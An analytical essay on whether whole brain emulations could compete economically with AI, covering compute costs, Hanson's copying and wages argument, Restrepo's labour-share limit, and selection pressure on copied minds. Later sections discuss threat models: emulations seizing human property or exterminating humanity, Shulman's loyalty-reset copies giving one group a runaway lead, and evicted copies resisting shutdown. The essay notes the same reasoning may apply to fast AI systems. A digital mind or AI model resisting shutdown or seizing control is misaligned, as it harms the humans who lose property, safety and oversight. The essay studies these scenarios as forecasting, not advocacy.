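Matching the brain's cognitive work may take far less computation than emulating the brain. Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that about 10¹⁵ operations per second could be enough, which is 14,000 times less than the model of Zanichelli and colleagues requires and about 600 times less than the memo's central case. A network that needed 10¹⁵ operations per second would occupy 8 to 15 H100s and cost $15 to $30 an hour, provided it also fitted in their memory. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Ray Kurzweil similarly estimated in 2005 that emulating the brain's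 synapses would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, but thought 10¹⁶ would be enough to do the same job as each brain region.

Both of the lower figures are for matching what a brain can do. They aren't evidence that anyone could compress a particular person's brain to that size and preserve that person.

A student network trained only on what the emulation says and does would be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary, but with far more detailed data. Engineers could do better by training a separate network for each brain region on the spikes that enter and leave it. The result might still be an emulation at a coarser level of detail, with the regions affecting one another as they did in the original. It is still an open question whether that level is fine enough to preserve a person.

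Long-term behaviour is especially hard to distil. The memo offers a guess that a network could learn to copy the next few seconds of an emulation's responses fairly cheaply, but expresses much less confidence about copying how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years. Training a network to do that would require running the emulation for years of subjective time. At $40,000 an hour, one year (8,766 hours) would cost $351 million and provide only one example of how that person might develop. If the emulation is conscious, it would also have to live through all of that time.

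An employer might not care whether a distilled copy of a good lawyer counted as an emulation, and the copy would sell either way if it were cheap and reliable. Someone who hopes to survive by being scanned could then find that a product with their skills and manner competes very well while they do not.

### Why AI is harder to match than a human worker

Cheaper chips do little to close the gap with AI. If an emulation needs G chips and an equally productive AI needs A, and both pay the same price p per chip, then the ratio of their costs is

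(G × p) ÷ (A × p) = G ÷ A

and the price of chips cancels out. A human professional's pay doesn't fall automatically when chips get cheaper, so the eight halvings that would make an emulation as cheap as a person could leave it exactly as far behind AI as before.

The memo estimates that the 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. If one copy does as much work as one person, the number of chips per emulation would have to halve 10 or 11 times to match AI, through better emulation methods rather than cheaper hardware. If future models need 100 chips each, the same chips could run only 200 copies, but matching AI would still take nearly eight halvings.

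Comparing prices for a finished product makes the gap look even wider. A 2,000-word document is about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for language model output. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, it costs between 3 and 9 cents. An emulation that took three hours to write it would cost $120,000, over a million times as much. This exaggerates the difference because it leaves out the many tokens a model may use to reason before it writes. Even with a hundred times as many tokens, the emulation would cost more than ten thousand times as much.

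AI developers can also switch to a better design whenever they find one, whereas engineers who redesign an emulation risk losing the person being emulated. Evolution built the brain from slow cells that had to grow, repair themselves and run on very little energy, and much of what the brain does serves the body. A faithful emulation has to reproduce all of this on hardware that suits it badly. AI models use the GPU circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers, which on an H100 are roughly eight to fifteen times as fast as the ordinary circuits a brain model has to use.

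The brain's design may be close to the best available for some kinds of thinking, in which case AI would end up costing about as much to run. The memo calls this unlikely, and the falling cost of AI supports that view. Emulation will probably arrive after human-level AI, so it would have to compete with systems that had already been improving for years.

In *WBE*, a talk at a Foresight Institute workshop, Cannell (2023) set a stricter test, the "economic parity challenge". He argued that if the point of emulation is to put copied brains to work, its total cost, including scanning and imaging as well as running, must be no higher than that of artificial general intelligence. He mainly compared the cost of imaging a brain with the cost of training an AI, since both are large expenses that come before any work gets done. He also discussed paying for costly emulations as an investment in making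 AI behave as intended, after which AI would take over the work.

The number of hours worked decides how much the up-front cost matters. If preparing an emulation costs F, its copies work H hours in total, and each hour costs c to run, then the full cost per hour is

F ÷ H + c.

At Schons's figure of $100 billion for a first human connectome, F ÷ H falls to $200 only after 500 million hours, or about 57,000 years of continuous running. A thousand copies running at once would take 57 years, or a little over two years at the memo's rough figure of $4 billion for a one-year scan. By Cannell's test, copying a few people many times is therefore a better investment than scanning many people once each. But Cannell listed the continuation of personal identity as a separate reason to pursue emulation, and someone who wants that may be willing to pay more than any employer would.

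### Work that buyers want a human mind to do

Some buyers may not accept AI as a substitute at any price. A family might want advice from a grandmother who would otherwise have died, a theatre company might want a particular playwright, and a court might have to use human jurors. In these markets an emulation competes with biological humans, so cheaper chips could make it competitive. Five to eight halvings in the price of chips would be enough, and none would be needed if the emulation's time already sold for more than its running cost.

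Unlike a biological person, an emulation could also work through the night, serve many clients at once as separate copies, and still be available a century later. It could delegate most of a project to AI and contribute only the few hours of judgement that the client wanted from a human. If the project were worth many millions of dollars, the client might be willing to pay even $40,000 an hour for that judgement.

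The demand might also be large. As AI makes other goods cheaper, people may spend a growing share of their income on things that only humans can provide. People uneasy about leaving decisions to machines might also pass laws reserving certain decisions for human minds. An emulation could take part in deliberations that had to go on for centuries.

The main difficulty is competition from biological humans, who can already do most of this work for about $200 an hour and are undoubtedly human. Buyers who pay extra for a human may not accept an emulation as one, especially if they suspect that it isn't conscious or has been edited. If they do accept it, some may also accept a distilled copy or a good AI imitation, which would be far cheaper. Demand for one particular person is the safest from AI, but few people have clients who would pay a large premium for them and nobody else.

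So premise 3 probably fails for ordinary cognitive work. Without that premise, the argument requires an emulation to live on its capital. At $40,000 an hour, a year of continuous life costs $351 million, which at a 5% return requires a fortune of about $7 billion. If the hourly cost halved eight times, the fortune required would be about $27 million. An emulation could also live fewer hours, since it needs only storage while paused. At one hour a day and the same reduced hourly cost, a year would cost about $57,000.

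## Wages and ownership once workers can be copied

Premise 4 is that the gains from emulation reach humans in general. Robin Hanson's main economic result counts against it. If someone can copy a worker for the price of hardware, the wage for that work falls to about the cost of running one more copy, however skilled the worker is.

### How copying lowers a wage

Hanson's example in Extropy is a contract lawyer who already lives as an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with nothing. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy's life to be worth living. That depends on whether the copy could earn enough to cover its hardware and some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that level, the copy doesn't need a gift, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and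 repay the loan from its earnings.

Say that w is the market wage for an hour of contract law, c is the running cost, and m is the least that a copy will accept for its own use on top of c. Another copy is worth making whenever

w > c + m

Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage w down, so copying stops when w = c + m. The result would be the same even if nearly every emulation refused to make copies, as long as a few agreed and didn't collude to keep wages up. Biological lawyers have to match the price, since clients have no reason to pay more for the same contract.

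Suppose a city has 1,000 biological contract lawyers who charge $200 an hour, and clients together spend $200,000 an hour on contract work whatever the rate. The cost of running a copy has fallen to $40 an hour, about what today's estimate would be after ten halvings, and copies want another $10 an hour for themselves. The wage settles at $50, and clients can hire 4,000 lawyers for what they used to spend on 1,000. If all the biological lawyers stay, they work alongside 3,000 copies and earn a quarter of their former pay. If they can't live on $50 an hour, they leave and copies do all the work. Suppliers of hardware and energy then collect $160,000 of the $200,000, and the copies keep $40,000.

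This result assumes that copies do the job as well as the original, that the law allows copying, that factories can keep making hardware at about the same cost, and that buyers don't mind who does the work. Hanson mentions several exceptions. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so janitors should be safe from competition for longer than programmers. A large family of copies may think too much alike for creative work. A family could also agree to limit its numbers, as a software company limits licences, but this only works if its members are better than competing workers. For example, if a family's lawyers do 20% more per hour than lawyers who charge $50, the family can charge about $60.

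### When AI does the same work

Now let purpose-built AI do the equivalent of an hour's work at a price a. Clients will choose whichever is cheaper, so the wage can't stay above

min(c + m, a)

The 2026 memo estimates how many AI models could share the chips that run one emulation. By that estimate, if an emulated lawyer costs $40 an hour to run, an AI would cost about two or three cents. Competition with the AI would push the lawyer's pay down to the same two or three cents an hour, so nobody would make a second emulated lawyer to do that job.

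AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* notes that AI is typically far cheaper than people at the tasks it can already do, such as transcription and routine translation. It predicts that even if an AGI cost as much as a human worker at first, it would cost a fraction of that within a year. If AI arrives before emulation, it will already have pushed wages down as Hanson expected emulations to do.

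Wages may rise before they fall. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines first take only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. People become more productive in the remaining jobs, so wages rise along with computer productivity. Once machines can do most jobs, wages can start falling as fast as computer prices. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) also finds a threshold, below which labour is scarce and wages stay high. Past that threshold, an extra worker is worth no more than the extra capital that could do the same tasks, and wages fall sharply. Good wages during the early years of automation are weak evidence about what comes later.

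### Restrepo's ceiling

The economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, derives a more general limit. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, writes the amount of each kind of work that gets done as

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power devoted to the task, and α is how much computing it takes to replicate one unit of human work. He assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task and that the world's computing power grows without limit. If computing costs p per unit, no employer will pay a person more than p × α, because computers could do the job for that. Hanson's running cost is roughly this limit when α is the computing that an emulation needs. If AI needs less, the lower figure applies.

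Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which an economy must keep expanding to grow (energy and logistics, for example), from supplementary work such as hospitality and live performance. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people. People alone may keep doing some supplementary work, but only if they do it for less than the computing would cost, which limits their wages.

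Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero. If h is the computing needed to replicate everyone's work and Q now stands for the world's total, the share can be at most

h ÷ (Q + h)

Restrepo uses estimates for the brain to put each person's work at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and puts today's total computing capacity at about 10²¹. For eight billion people, h is then at least 8 × 10²⁴, so the limit is close to 100% and rules out almost nothing. Computing capacity would have to grow 8,000-fold on the low estimate, or eight-million-fold on the high one, for the limit to fall to 50%. The limit could fall much sooner if AI can do a person's work with far less computing than a brain uses.

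Total wages can rise even if labour's share of output falls. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* points out that total wages are output multiplied by labour's share, and that economic theory alone isn't enough to predict which will change more. If labour's share fell from 60% to 0.6% while output rose a hundredfold, total wages would not change.

Restrepo argues that total wages would rise. A representative group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what it produced before. If the group could make more there than it earned outside, the move would increase total output. But competitive markets already maximise output, so workers outside the zone must earn at least as much as they could make inside it. This holds for workers as a whole, but some could still lose.

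The argument also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone needs land, energy or minerals, it has to outbid the AI economy for them. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that land and energy will probably be the limit in the long run, since investment can't create more of them, and that wages could then fall below what a person needs to live. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and returns to land would still rise, but workers who own no land could still be worse off. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation at all, and that workers moving from today's partly automated economy might do worse.

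Some work might escape the limit because computing can't replace it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators care that a human is making the effort. In the model in Bara (2025), *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, workers keep half of all income indefinitely if half of output depends on physical tasks that only people can do. If those tasks can be automated but doing so is very expensive, the protection is temporary. In his example, computers take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, when labour's share of income reaches zero.

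Bara's example has only about 500,000 full-time workers, so the dates are purely illustrative. Physical work would also protect biological people better than emulations, because it protects people only while robots are clumsy, and an emulation would need one of those robots to do the work. If robots were clumsy because they lacked a good enough mind, emulations could provide it, and Hanson thought the brain's skill with physical objects would be one of their strengths. But emulations would then be taking the jobs that biological people still had.

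### Growth, retirement and a few much-copied people

Hanson is much more optimistic about people who own things, partly because he expects extremely fast growth. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* starts from the fact that factories can double the stock of physical capital in weeks or months, while the supply of workers grows slowly. Doubling machines without doubling workers raises output by only about a quarter in a standard model. If factories could also make workers, output would simply be

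Y = A × K

where K is all capital, including the hardware that emulations run on, and A is how much each unit produces. Doubling K would double output, and Hanson thinks an economy like this could double every month or so.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, as quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, offers two pieces of evidence on how fast an economy of copied workers could double. Some 3D printers can print about half their own parts in three days, so if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Hanson also extrapolates from the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, which suggests a doubling time of a week to a month.

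Monthly doubling assumes that no other input runs short. It would multiply output 4,096-fold in a year. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 170,000 terawatts, so if energy use grew as fast as output, it would exceed the sunlight after about 13 months. Emulations might use energy more efficiently or collect it in space, but at that pace something other than labour would soon become scarce. Hanson's older formal model, with cautious assumptions, gives growth of about 40% a year, or a doubling roughly every two years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) concludes that AI could plausibly speed up growth about tenfold, but that high confidence in even that is unwarranted.

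Biological people could then live on their investments. Someone with $1,000 in shares that kept pace with Hanson's economy would have about $4 million after a year, compared with $1,400 at 40% annual growth. Most people have modest savings, so the number who could retire depends heavily on the growth rate.

The outcome for humans also depends on who owns the capital. *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009) quotes Hanson as saying that human incomes can rise quickly if humans keep a constant fraction of capital, perhaps including a claim on the machines' wages. In 1994 he advised people to diversify early, for example by selling part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. Many people own little apart from their ability to work. In a passage from his book quoted in *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson warns that humans with no assets are likely to starve unless they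 can steal or get help from charity or government. He also expects in the book that humans' share of total wealth will eventually become small, because they would invest less well than emulations and spend more of their returns.

Hanson's claim that a few people would supply most of the copies requires scanning to be expensive and copying cheap. A first human scan, estimated at $4 billion to $100 billion, would certainly be expensive enough. The first families of copies would have more experience and an established reputation, and employers often like standardised workers. But they would keep their lead only if old minds stayed useful. Hanson suspects that an emulation might lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or thousand subjective years, in which case its family would train new copies from a younger backup. If scanning became cheap, people scanned later could compete on ability,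 and more people would have a chance to be copied.

### Who gets a copy's earnings

Four parties might gain from a copy's work: the person whose brain was scanned, the copy, the owner of the hardware, and biological people with savings. In the lawyer example, an hour of the copy's work sells for $200 at first, and running the copy for that hour costs $40. The table shows who gets the remaining $160.

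| Who has the right to the earnings | Early on, at $200 an hour | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| The copy | The copy keeps $160 | The wage is $50 and the copy keeps $10 |
| Investors who paid for the scan | Investors get up to $150 and the copy keeps $10 | Investors get nothing and the copy keeps $10 |
| The person scanned, through a licence | The licence holder gets up to $150 and the copy keeps $10 | The licence pays only if this lawyer is better than the others |
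| A firm that owns the copy | The firm keeps $160 | The wage is $40 and nobody keeps anything |

Free copies can't hold out for their $10 if the law lets firms own other copies outright. Those firms can sell an hour of work for $40, so free copies must accept that price or lose the work. A law that lets each copy keep its own earnings therefore has to cover nearly everyone in the market to work.

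The table is based on the assumption that chips are plentiful. If they are scarce, a firm that can sell an hour's work for $200 and needs to pay the copy only $10 will pay up to $190 to rent the hardware for that hour. Most of the early gains then go to chip owners, until factories make enough chips to meet demand.

Licensing their copies could make the first few people scanned very rich, but scanning kills the biological person. If the emulation is not the same person, the money goes to heirs and to a different mind with the dead person's memories. Biological people who own shares in the lenders or chip makers gain, and everyone gains from cheaper legal work.

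Governments could spread the gains further with taxes. In 1994 Hanson preferred taxing emulations and copying to banning them, and would have given the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. He noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

Official figures might not show this. If each copy is legally a person, its $50 counts as wages, and labour's share of the income from contracts looks high even though $40 goes straight to the hardware's owner. If a firm owns the copy, the same $40 counts as a business expense.

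### Caplan's objections

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, mostly agrees with him about wages. In a post on Econlib, Caplan restates their shared conclusion that pay for both humans and robots will fall to subsistence, while humans who own land, capital and robots will consume far more. They disagree about how fast the economy would grow and who would end up owning it.

Caplan calls monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects zoning, regulation, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to slow growth, and would be amazed if emulations even doubled the current growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation able to dominate the world by removing obstacles would find a way to remove them. Caplan replies in *The Age of Em: Reply to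 Robin* that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks. This is a good argument against monthly doubling, but it gives little reason to rule out growth of 20% or 40% a year.

Caplan and Hanson's longest argument is about ownership. Caplan asks why anyone would copy independent-minded people when they could copy humble workaholics, treat them as property and threaten them, which would leave humans owning all the wealth. Hanson replies that most people in history weren't slaves, and that pain motivates people mainly in routine physical work. Caplan objects that the research behind this claim about pain covers workers who are free to quit, and points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), a post by an economic historian, says that some of the claims in Hanson's review of the history are wrong.

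Caplan is right about the limits of that research, though one Soviet project is weak evidence too. Neither point settles who gets the earnings, because an owner could treat a copy kindly and still keep everything it made. Hanson has a better reply in *Caplan Debate Status*. The first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either be volunteers who expected decent treatment or be killed against their will. Volunteers could therefore bargain for ownership of their copies' earnings. But someone who is already dying may not bargain hard, and a contract would not protect copies made by thieves.

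Caplan also tested Hanson's forecasts by checking five random pages of the book, and judged Hanson about 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson used the same comments to put the figure at 63%, or only 31% without the objections that assumed emulations would be like robots. Much of the dispute is therefore about which people get copied.

Another objection concerns the retired humans. Hanson's book calls it "a reasonable hope" that emulations would leave them alone, since both groups would rely on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan notes that emulations in the book live through millennia in one human year. If each of their generations had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, then over about 100 generations the chance would be

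1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Hanson said he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. When Caplan asked directly whether the calculation was wrong, Hanson replied without saying whether it was. After a public debate in October, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson gave a 30% chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%.

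The calculation depends on how fast emulations run. At five times human speed, which already looks optimistic on current hardware, 100 generations of 25 subjective years each would take 500 calendar years. But the same reasoning could apply to fast AI systems, which may change their aims in far less than a generation.

Caplan thinks the danger to biological humans disappears if emulations are docile. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, his summary of the dispute, he predicts that biological humans will stay in charge of robot-like emulations, but that human-like ones will probably do terrible things to biological humans. On his view, biological owners are safest if emulations own nothing. That would be a poor outcome for anyone who became an emulation to keep up with AI.

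### Whether productive work protects an income

Even if premise 3 were true and emulations could work exactly as cheaply as AI, competition would still drive their wages down to their running costs. An emulation could pay for its next hour but save nothing, so its share of a growing economy would shrink towards zero. If the price of electricity rose even slightly above what its customers would cover, it would have to stop running.

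Workers earn a premium only if they are hard to replace, and copying makes them easy to replace. Income therefore has to come from property or from law. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, as forecast, and each rents for $2 an hour, the gross rent would be about $88 a year for each of eight billion people. This dividend could become generous if computing capacity grew thousands of times larger and its rental price held.

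Hanson argues that redistribution among humans would do little economic harm once they had all retired, because it couldn't discourage them from working. Caplan thinks humans would tax the emulations instead, which could discourage the emulations from working. Either policy needs a government willing to carry it out, and Thompson and colleagues warn that great inequality could give AI firms' shareholders overwhelming political power.

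Workers have often won concessions by threatening to stop work. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, whereas in an AGI economy nobody would miss them. Emulations doing essential work would have this power only as long as neither AI nor more willing copies could replace them.

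## Whether human-like minds would last under long competition

Competition could push an emulation's wages down to its running cost and change what kind of mind does the work. Premise 5 is that emulations stay human-like despite this competition. The main reason to doubt it is natural selection, which would act on any minds that are copied, differ from one another and need scarce hardware.

### The selection argument

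The argument has four steps:

1. Engineers can edit emulations, or emulations can edit themselves.
2. Some edited versions do the same work at a lower cost.
3. Whoever pays for copies chooses the cheaper versions, which soon do most of the work.
4. A trait that costs resources and earns nothing therefore gets rarer with each round of copying, however much people value it.

Suppose an unedited emulated lawyer costs $40 an hour to run, and editing out her love of music saves $1 an hour. Even if nobody dislikes music, competition among edited copies pushes the price of her work down to $39 an hour, so the unedited lawyer loses $1 for every hour she works.

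In his 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom argued against assuming that evolution will keep producing things people value because it has done so in the past. He described two scenarios in which it might not. In one, emulated people hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, because modules built to a common standard work together better than whole human minds do. The result might be a very productive economy in which nobody is conscious. In the other, minds give up play, humour and art. People may have evolved these activities partly to show potential mates and allies how healthy and clever they were, and emulations could find more efficient ways to prove their abilities.

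Selection would start before anyone edited an emulation, because somebody has to choose whom to scan. In his posts on Econlib, Caplan expects employers to copy docile workers. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of people who would mind very little if a copy of them were deleted after a day's work. They would volunteer for jobs that require this, so they would supply most of the copies. Choosing among existing people can't produce a mind outside the human range, but it could produce a population that almost nobody alive today would recognise as typical.

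### How hard it would be to edit a mind

Hanson told Scientific American that emulations would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, including desires that are no longer useful. Programmers use the term for software so tangled that changing one part breaks others. If the brain is like that, an engineer might be unable to remove an emulated lawyer's love of music without also damaging her judgement.

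Hanson debated this with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson expected engineers to make early emulations cheaper by "several orders of magnitude", by cutting corners while checking that the emulation stayed sane. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also upgrade it. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed, so much of the saving would come from removing the excess.

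An emulation would need roughly a thousandfold improvement to match the running cost of today's AI. If Yudkowsky is right, engineers can't make premise 3 true without also learning how to rewrite people, which threatens premise 5. Hanson's reply avoids this problem only if most of the saving comes from simplifying low-level biology. For example, a programmer could simplify the model of a cell membrane without learning why anyone enjoys music.

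Editors may not need to understand the brain to improve an emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a trial-and-error method. A firm would make thousands or millions of copies of one emulation and try a different change on each, such as a new way of teaching or a software version of a drug or brain surgery. Most changes would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. The firm would delete the failures, copy whichever version worked best, and start again, which would be monstrous if the copies were conscious. Evolution produced the brain's tangled code by much the same method, so the tangle is a weaker barrier to editing than it first appears.

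Emulations might also edit themselves for reasons unrelated to work. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, accepts that competition and selection operate everywhere. He argues that a thinking being mainly needs a consistent reward mechanism directed at survival, but that some will learn to modify their own rewards to get more of them. He thinks humans have already begun to do this. A mind without a fixed purpose may then become nihilistic. Competition would remove minds that switched on their own pleasure and stopped working, but the rest might care about little except surviving.

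### Hanson's case for human-like software

Hanson accepts that competition will be intense but doubts that human-like minds must lose. Machines have gained on people partly because human software has only been able to run on human brains. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson argues that once both kinds of software run on the same chips, the result depends on which is better at each task.

Hanson gives his fullest answer in *A Tangled Task Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He calls a task tangled if it belongs to a dense network of tasks that people have to coordinate closely. Managing a team, resolving conflicts, judging quality and developing strategy tend to be tangled. Monitoring, moving objects and repairing equipment are less so. A brain can hold only a limited number of mental tools, but evolution had a very long time to connect them well. Programmers have built substitutes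 for many of these tools but have little idea how to integrate them well. Hanson therefore expects ordinary software to win the less tangled tasks first, while descendants of human minds may keep the tangled ones for a long time.

Hanson's earlier point that the world economy is adapted to human minds applies here too. He compares the brain to an old computer system that a company keeps because everything else depends on it. He suggests that even heavily modified descendants might keep two of the brain's most connected networks. One manages attention and decisions, and the other handles long-term memory, mind-wandering and self-reflection. If he is right about the second network, selection might preserve a good part of what people value because it would be useful at work.

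Hanson informally polled his Twitter followers twice in August 2017. In one poll, he asked which current kind of software most software in the distant future would resemble. In the other, he asked them to suppose that only brain-like software and software like today's existed, and to say where each would win. Only a quarter of respondents to the second poll expected brain-like software to lose badly. Most of those who expected it to lose overall did so because they thought entirely new kinds of software would appear. Hanson concluded that they had no specific reason to think human-like software was inferior, only a general belief that competition and innovation change everything.

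People who follow an economist on Twitter are not a representative sample, and the polls came before large language models, which are arguably the new kind of software that the respondents expected. Hanson based his claims about poor integration mostly on programs that people write piece by piece, whereas training adjusts all of a neural network's parts together. Language models also got better at interpreting and advising, tasks that Hanson listed as tangled, while robots remained clumsy at moving objects, which he listed as less tangled.

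Hanson still has a point about integration, since a model that advises well may not be able to run a firm. But he also concludes that our descendants will probably "change a lot as they evolve over time". A world run by distant descendants of human software could satisfy him even if premise 5 were false in that world.

### Is there a middle ground between easy and hard editing?

Another argument is that whole emulated people have no lasting place in the economy, whether they are easy or hard to modify. If they are easy to modify, employers will remove whatever the job doesn't require and run what is left, which is a brain-derived component and no longer a person. If they are hard to modify, they will stay much the same while purpose-built AI improves every year and overtakes them.

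Write P for the cost of getting a job done by a whole emulated person, B for the cost with a brain-derived component, and A for the cost with AI. An employer who cares only about price hires the person only if

P < B and P < A

A component is a person with parts removed, so it costs less to run. It can be more expensive overall only if the missing parts would have helped with the job, or if removing them safely costs more than it saves. A commenter on Hanson's post gives the examples of a programmer, who doesn't need a sex drive or a wish for personal glory, and a help-line worker, who would do better if insults never hurt. But a treaty negotiator may need nearly everything a person has, including pride and the ability to take offence, to understand the people on the other side.

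A middle ground could exist for the most tangled jobs, as long as AI stays worse at them. It would shrink whenever AI improved or someone found a safe way to remove another part of the mind. The argument also depends on editing being either easy or hard overall, but the difficulty probably varies by trait. Engineers might learn to reduce tiredness long before they could alter loyalty or love, and an emulation that never got tired would still be fairly human.

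A middle ground could also be temporary. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, calls emulation "not a stable resting point". If deep editing took 20 years to develop after the first emulation, and emulations ran at five times human speed, they would have a subjective century of fairly human life. That might be long enough for them to help design safe AI, which interested Salamon, but the proposal to compete with AI in the long run requires them to stay human-like for much longer.

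### Superorganisms

Competition could change how emulations live even if nobody edited their minds. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. Worker bees are a biological parallel.

The simplest advantage is that a superorganism can always use a worker at their best. It saves the state of a rested, focused emulation, makes a copy for each short task, and deletes the copy afterwards. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps properly once. Every copy starts from that morning and operates until tired, then another takes over. The original could take a holiday every day while a thousand copies worked, each remembering a life of holidays.

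Using copies that work until they are deleted could save a lot of money. An emulated lawyer who works eight hours a day and spends the other sixteen asleep or off duty still has to pay for 24 hours of computing. If computing costs $40 an hour, that comes to $960 a day, or $120 for each hour of work. Copies that never rest cost about $40 for each hour of work. They are best suited to tasks that don't depend on what the worker learned the day before, since each copy's memories are deleted with it.

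According to Shulman, a group with shared aims could also limit its numbers to keep its prices up without relying on copyright law. It could test one emulation's loyalty exhaustively, copy it, and replace each copy before experience changed its values. It could also take greater risks in war. In his example, a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could treat the deaths as routine deletions and replace the lost copies.

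Some people already have attitudes suited to being copied and deleted. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Deleting a copy after a day is different, because the original and the copy have both gone on living since they separated, but some people might regard it as no worse than forgetting a night out. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

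In *Shulman On Superorgs*, another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson objects that shared values are hard to maintain, especially in large groups. Teams usually share more values than nations, even though nations would gain a great deal from better coordination. Copies that learn different jobs can't easily merge what they have learned, so a group that keeps returning to one saved mind would innovate less. He also thinks contracts, property and trade would bring most of the benefits. For example, before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to run.

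Hanson's objections are good reasons to doubt that one superorganism would take over the world, but they give much less support to premise 5. The contracts he describes would also favour people who accept being switched off when the money runs out. He expects milder selection than Shulman does, and he expects emulations to keep their own aims, but most would still have a very unusual attitude to death.

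Superorganisms would not necessarily help emulations compete with AI either. According to the abstract of *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), the same pressures apply to any intelligent software that people can copy. AI developers could gain the advantages of deleting copies without first finding a person willing to be deleted.

### Whether one group could take control

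In the 2008 debate, Hanson also expected the first team that made a cheap emulation to face many competitors and frequent leaks, and to have a lead of not much more than a year. He thought the team might become enormously rich, but he saw no reason for it to take over the world.

Shulman, who contributed guest posts, thought the lead could grow. Let s be the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, h the project's hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

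ds/dt = h × e(s)

Better emulations raise e, which puts more researchers to work on the next improvement. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times as much hardware makes each interval a tenth as long. If e rises more slowly, progress is slower. Nobody knows how e would behave, so the equation shows that a runaway lead is possible but not that it is likely. Hanson objected that rivals could invest in research too. Shulman answered that the leader would get far more research for its money, because only the leader could hire cheap emulated researchers.

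Shulman then described a government that scans only loyal experts, makes millions of copies of them and regularly restores the copies to saved states to keep their loyalty from drifting. Hanson said this sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and that war was rare and getting rarer. But if abilities doubled every month, as Hanson expects of a mature emulation economy, the leader would be about 4,000 times as capable as a rival one year behind. Early growth would probably be much slower, which makes Hanson's view more plausible for the first few years.

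Shulman's best argument in the debate concerns evicting emulations that can't pay for their hardware. In one example, a data centre runs millions of copies of a programmer called Alice. When a new programming language comes into use, copies of Bob, who knows it, can do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay, so the owner is about to switch them all off. If they fight back, perhaps with help from others who expect the same fate, property rights may collapse. If they don't resist, someone has found a way to make emulations obedient enough to accept their own mass death, and whoever can do that could also build an army to take over the world.

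The dilemma is somewhat oversimplified. The owner could store the Alices instead of deleting them, the Alices could have bought insurance, and Hanson's contracts might make eviction seem normal. But these arrangements would have to succeed repeatedly, because every important new skill could put another few million copies out of work.

### What could stop the selection

A law could forbid certain edits, or guarantee each copy a minimum length of life. Such a law would need inspectors who could tell an edited mind from an unedited one, and every major state would have to enforce it. Hanson expected strict limits on cheap emulations to create a huge black market. Shulman adds that a state without such limits could outgrow the others. If that state's economy doubled every two weeks, a rival that waited six months before copying its policy would fall behind by a factor of about 8,000. But if breaking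 the rules added only two percentage points to annual growth, a state that broke them would take about 35 years to double its relative size, which leaves time for negotiation and sanctions. Whether law can preserve human-like minds depends heavily on how fast the economy grows.

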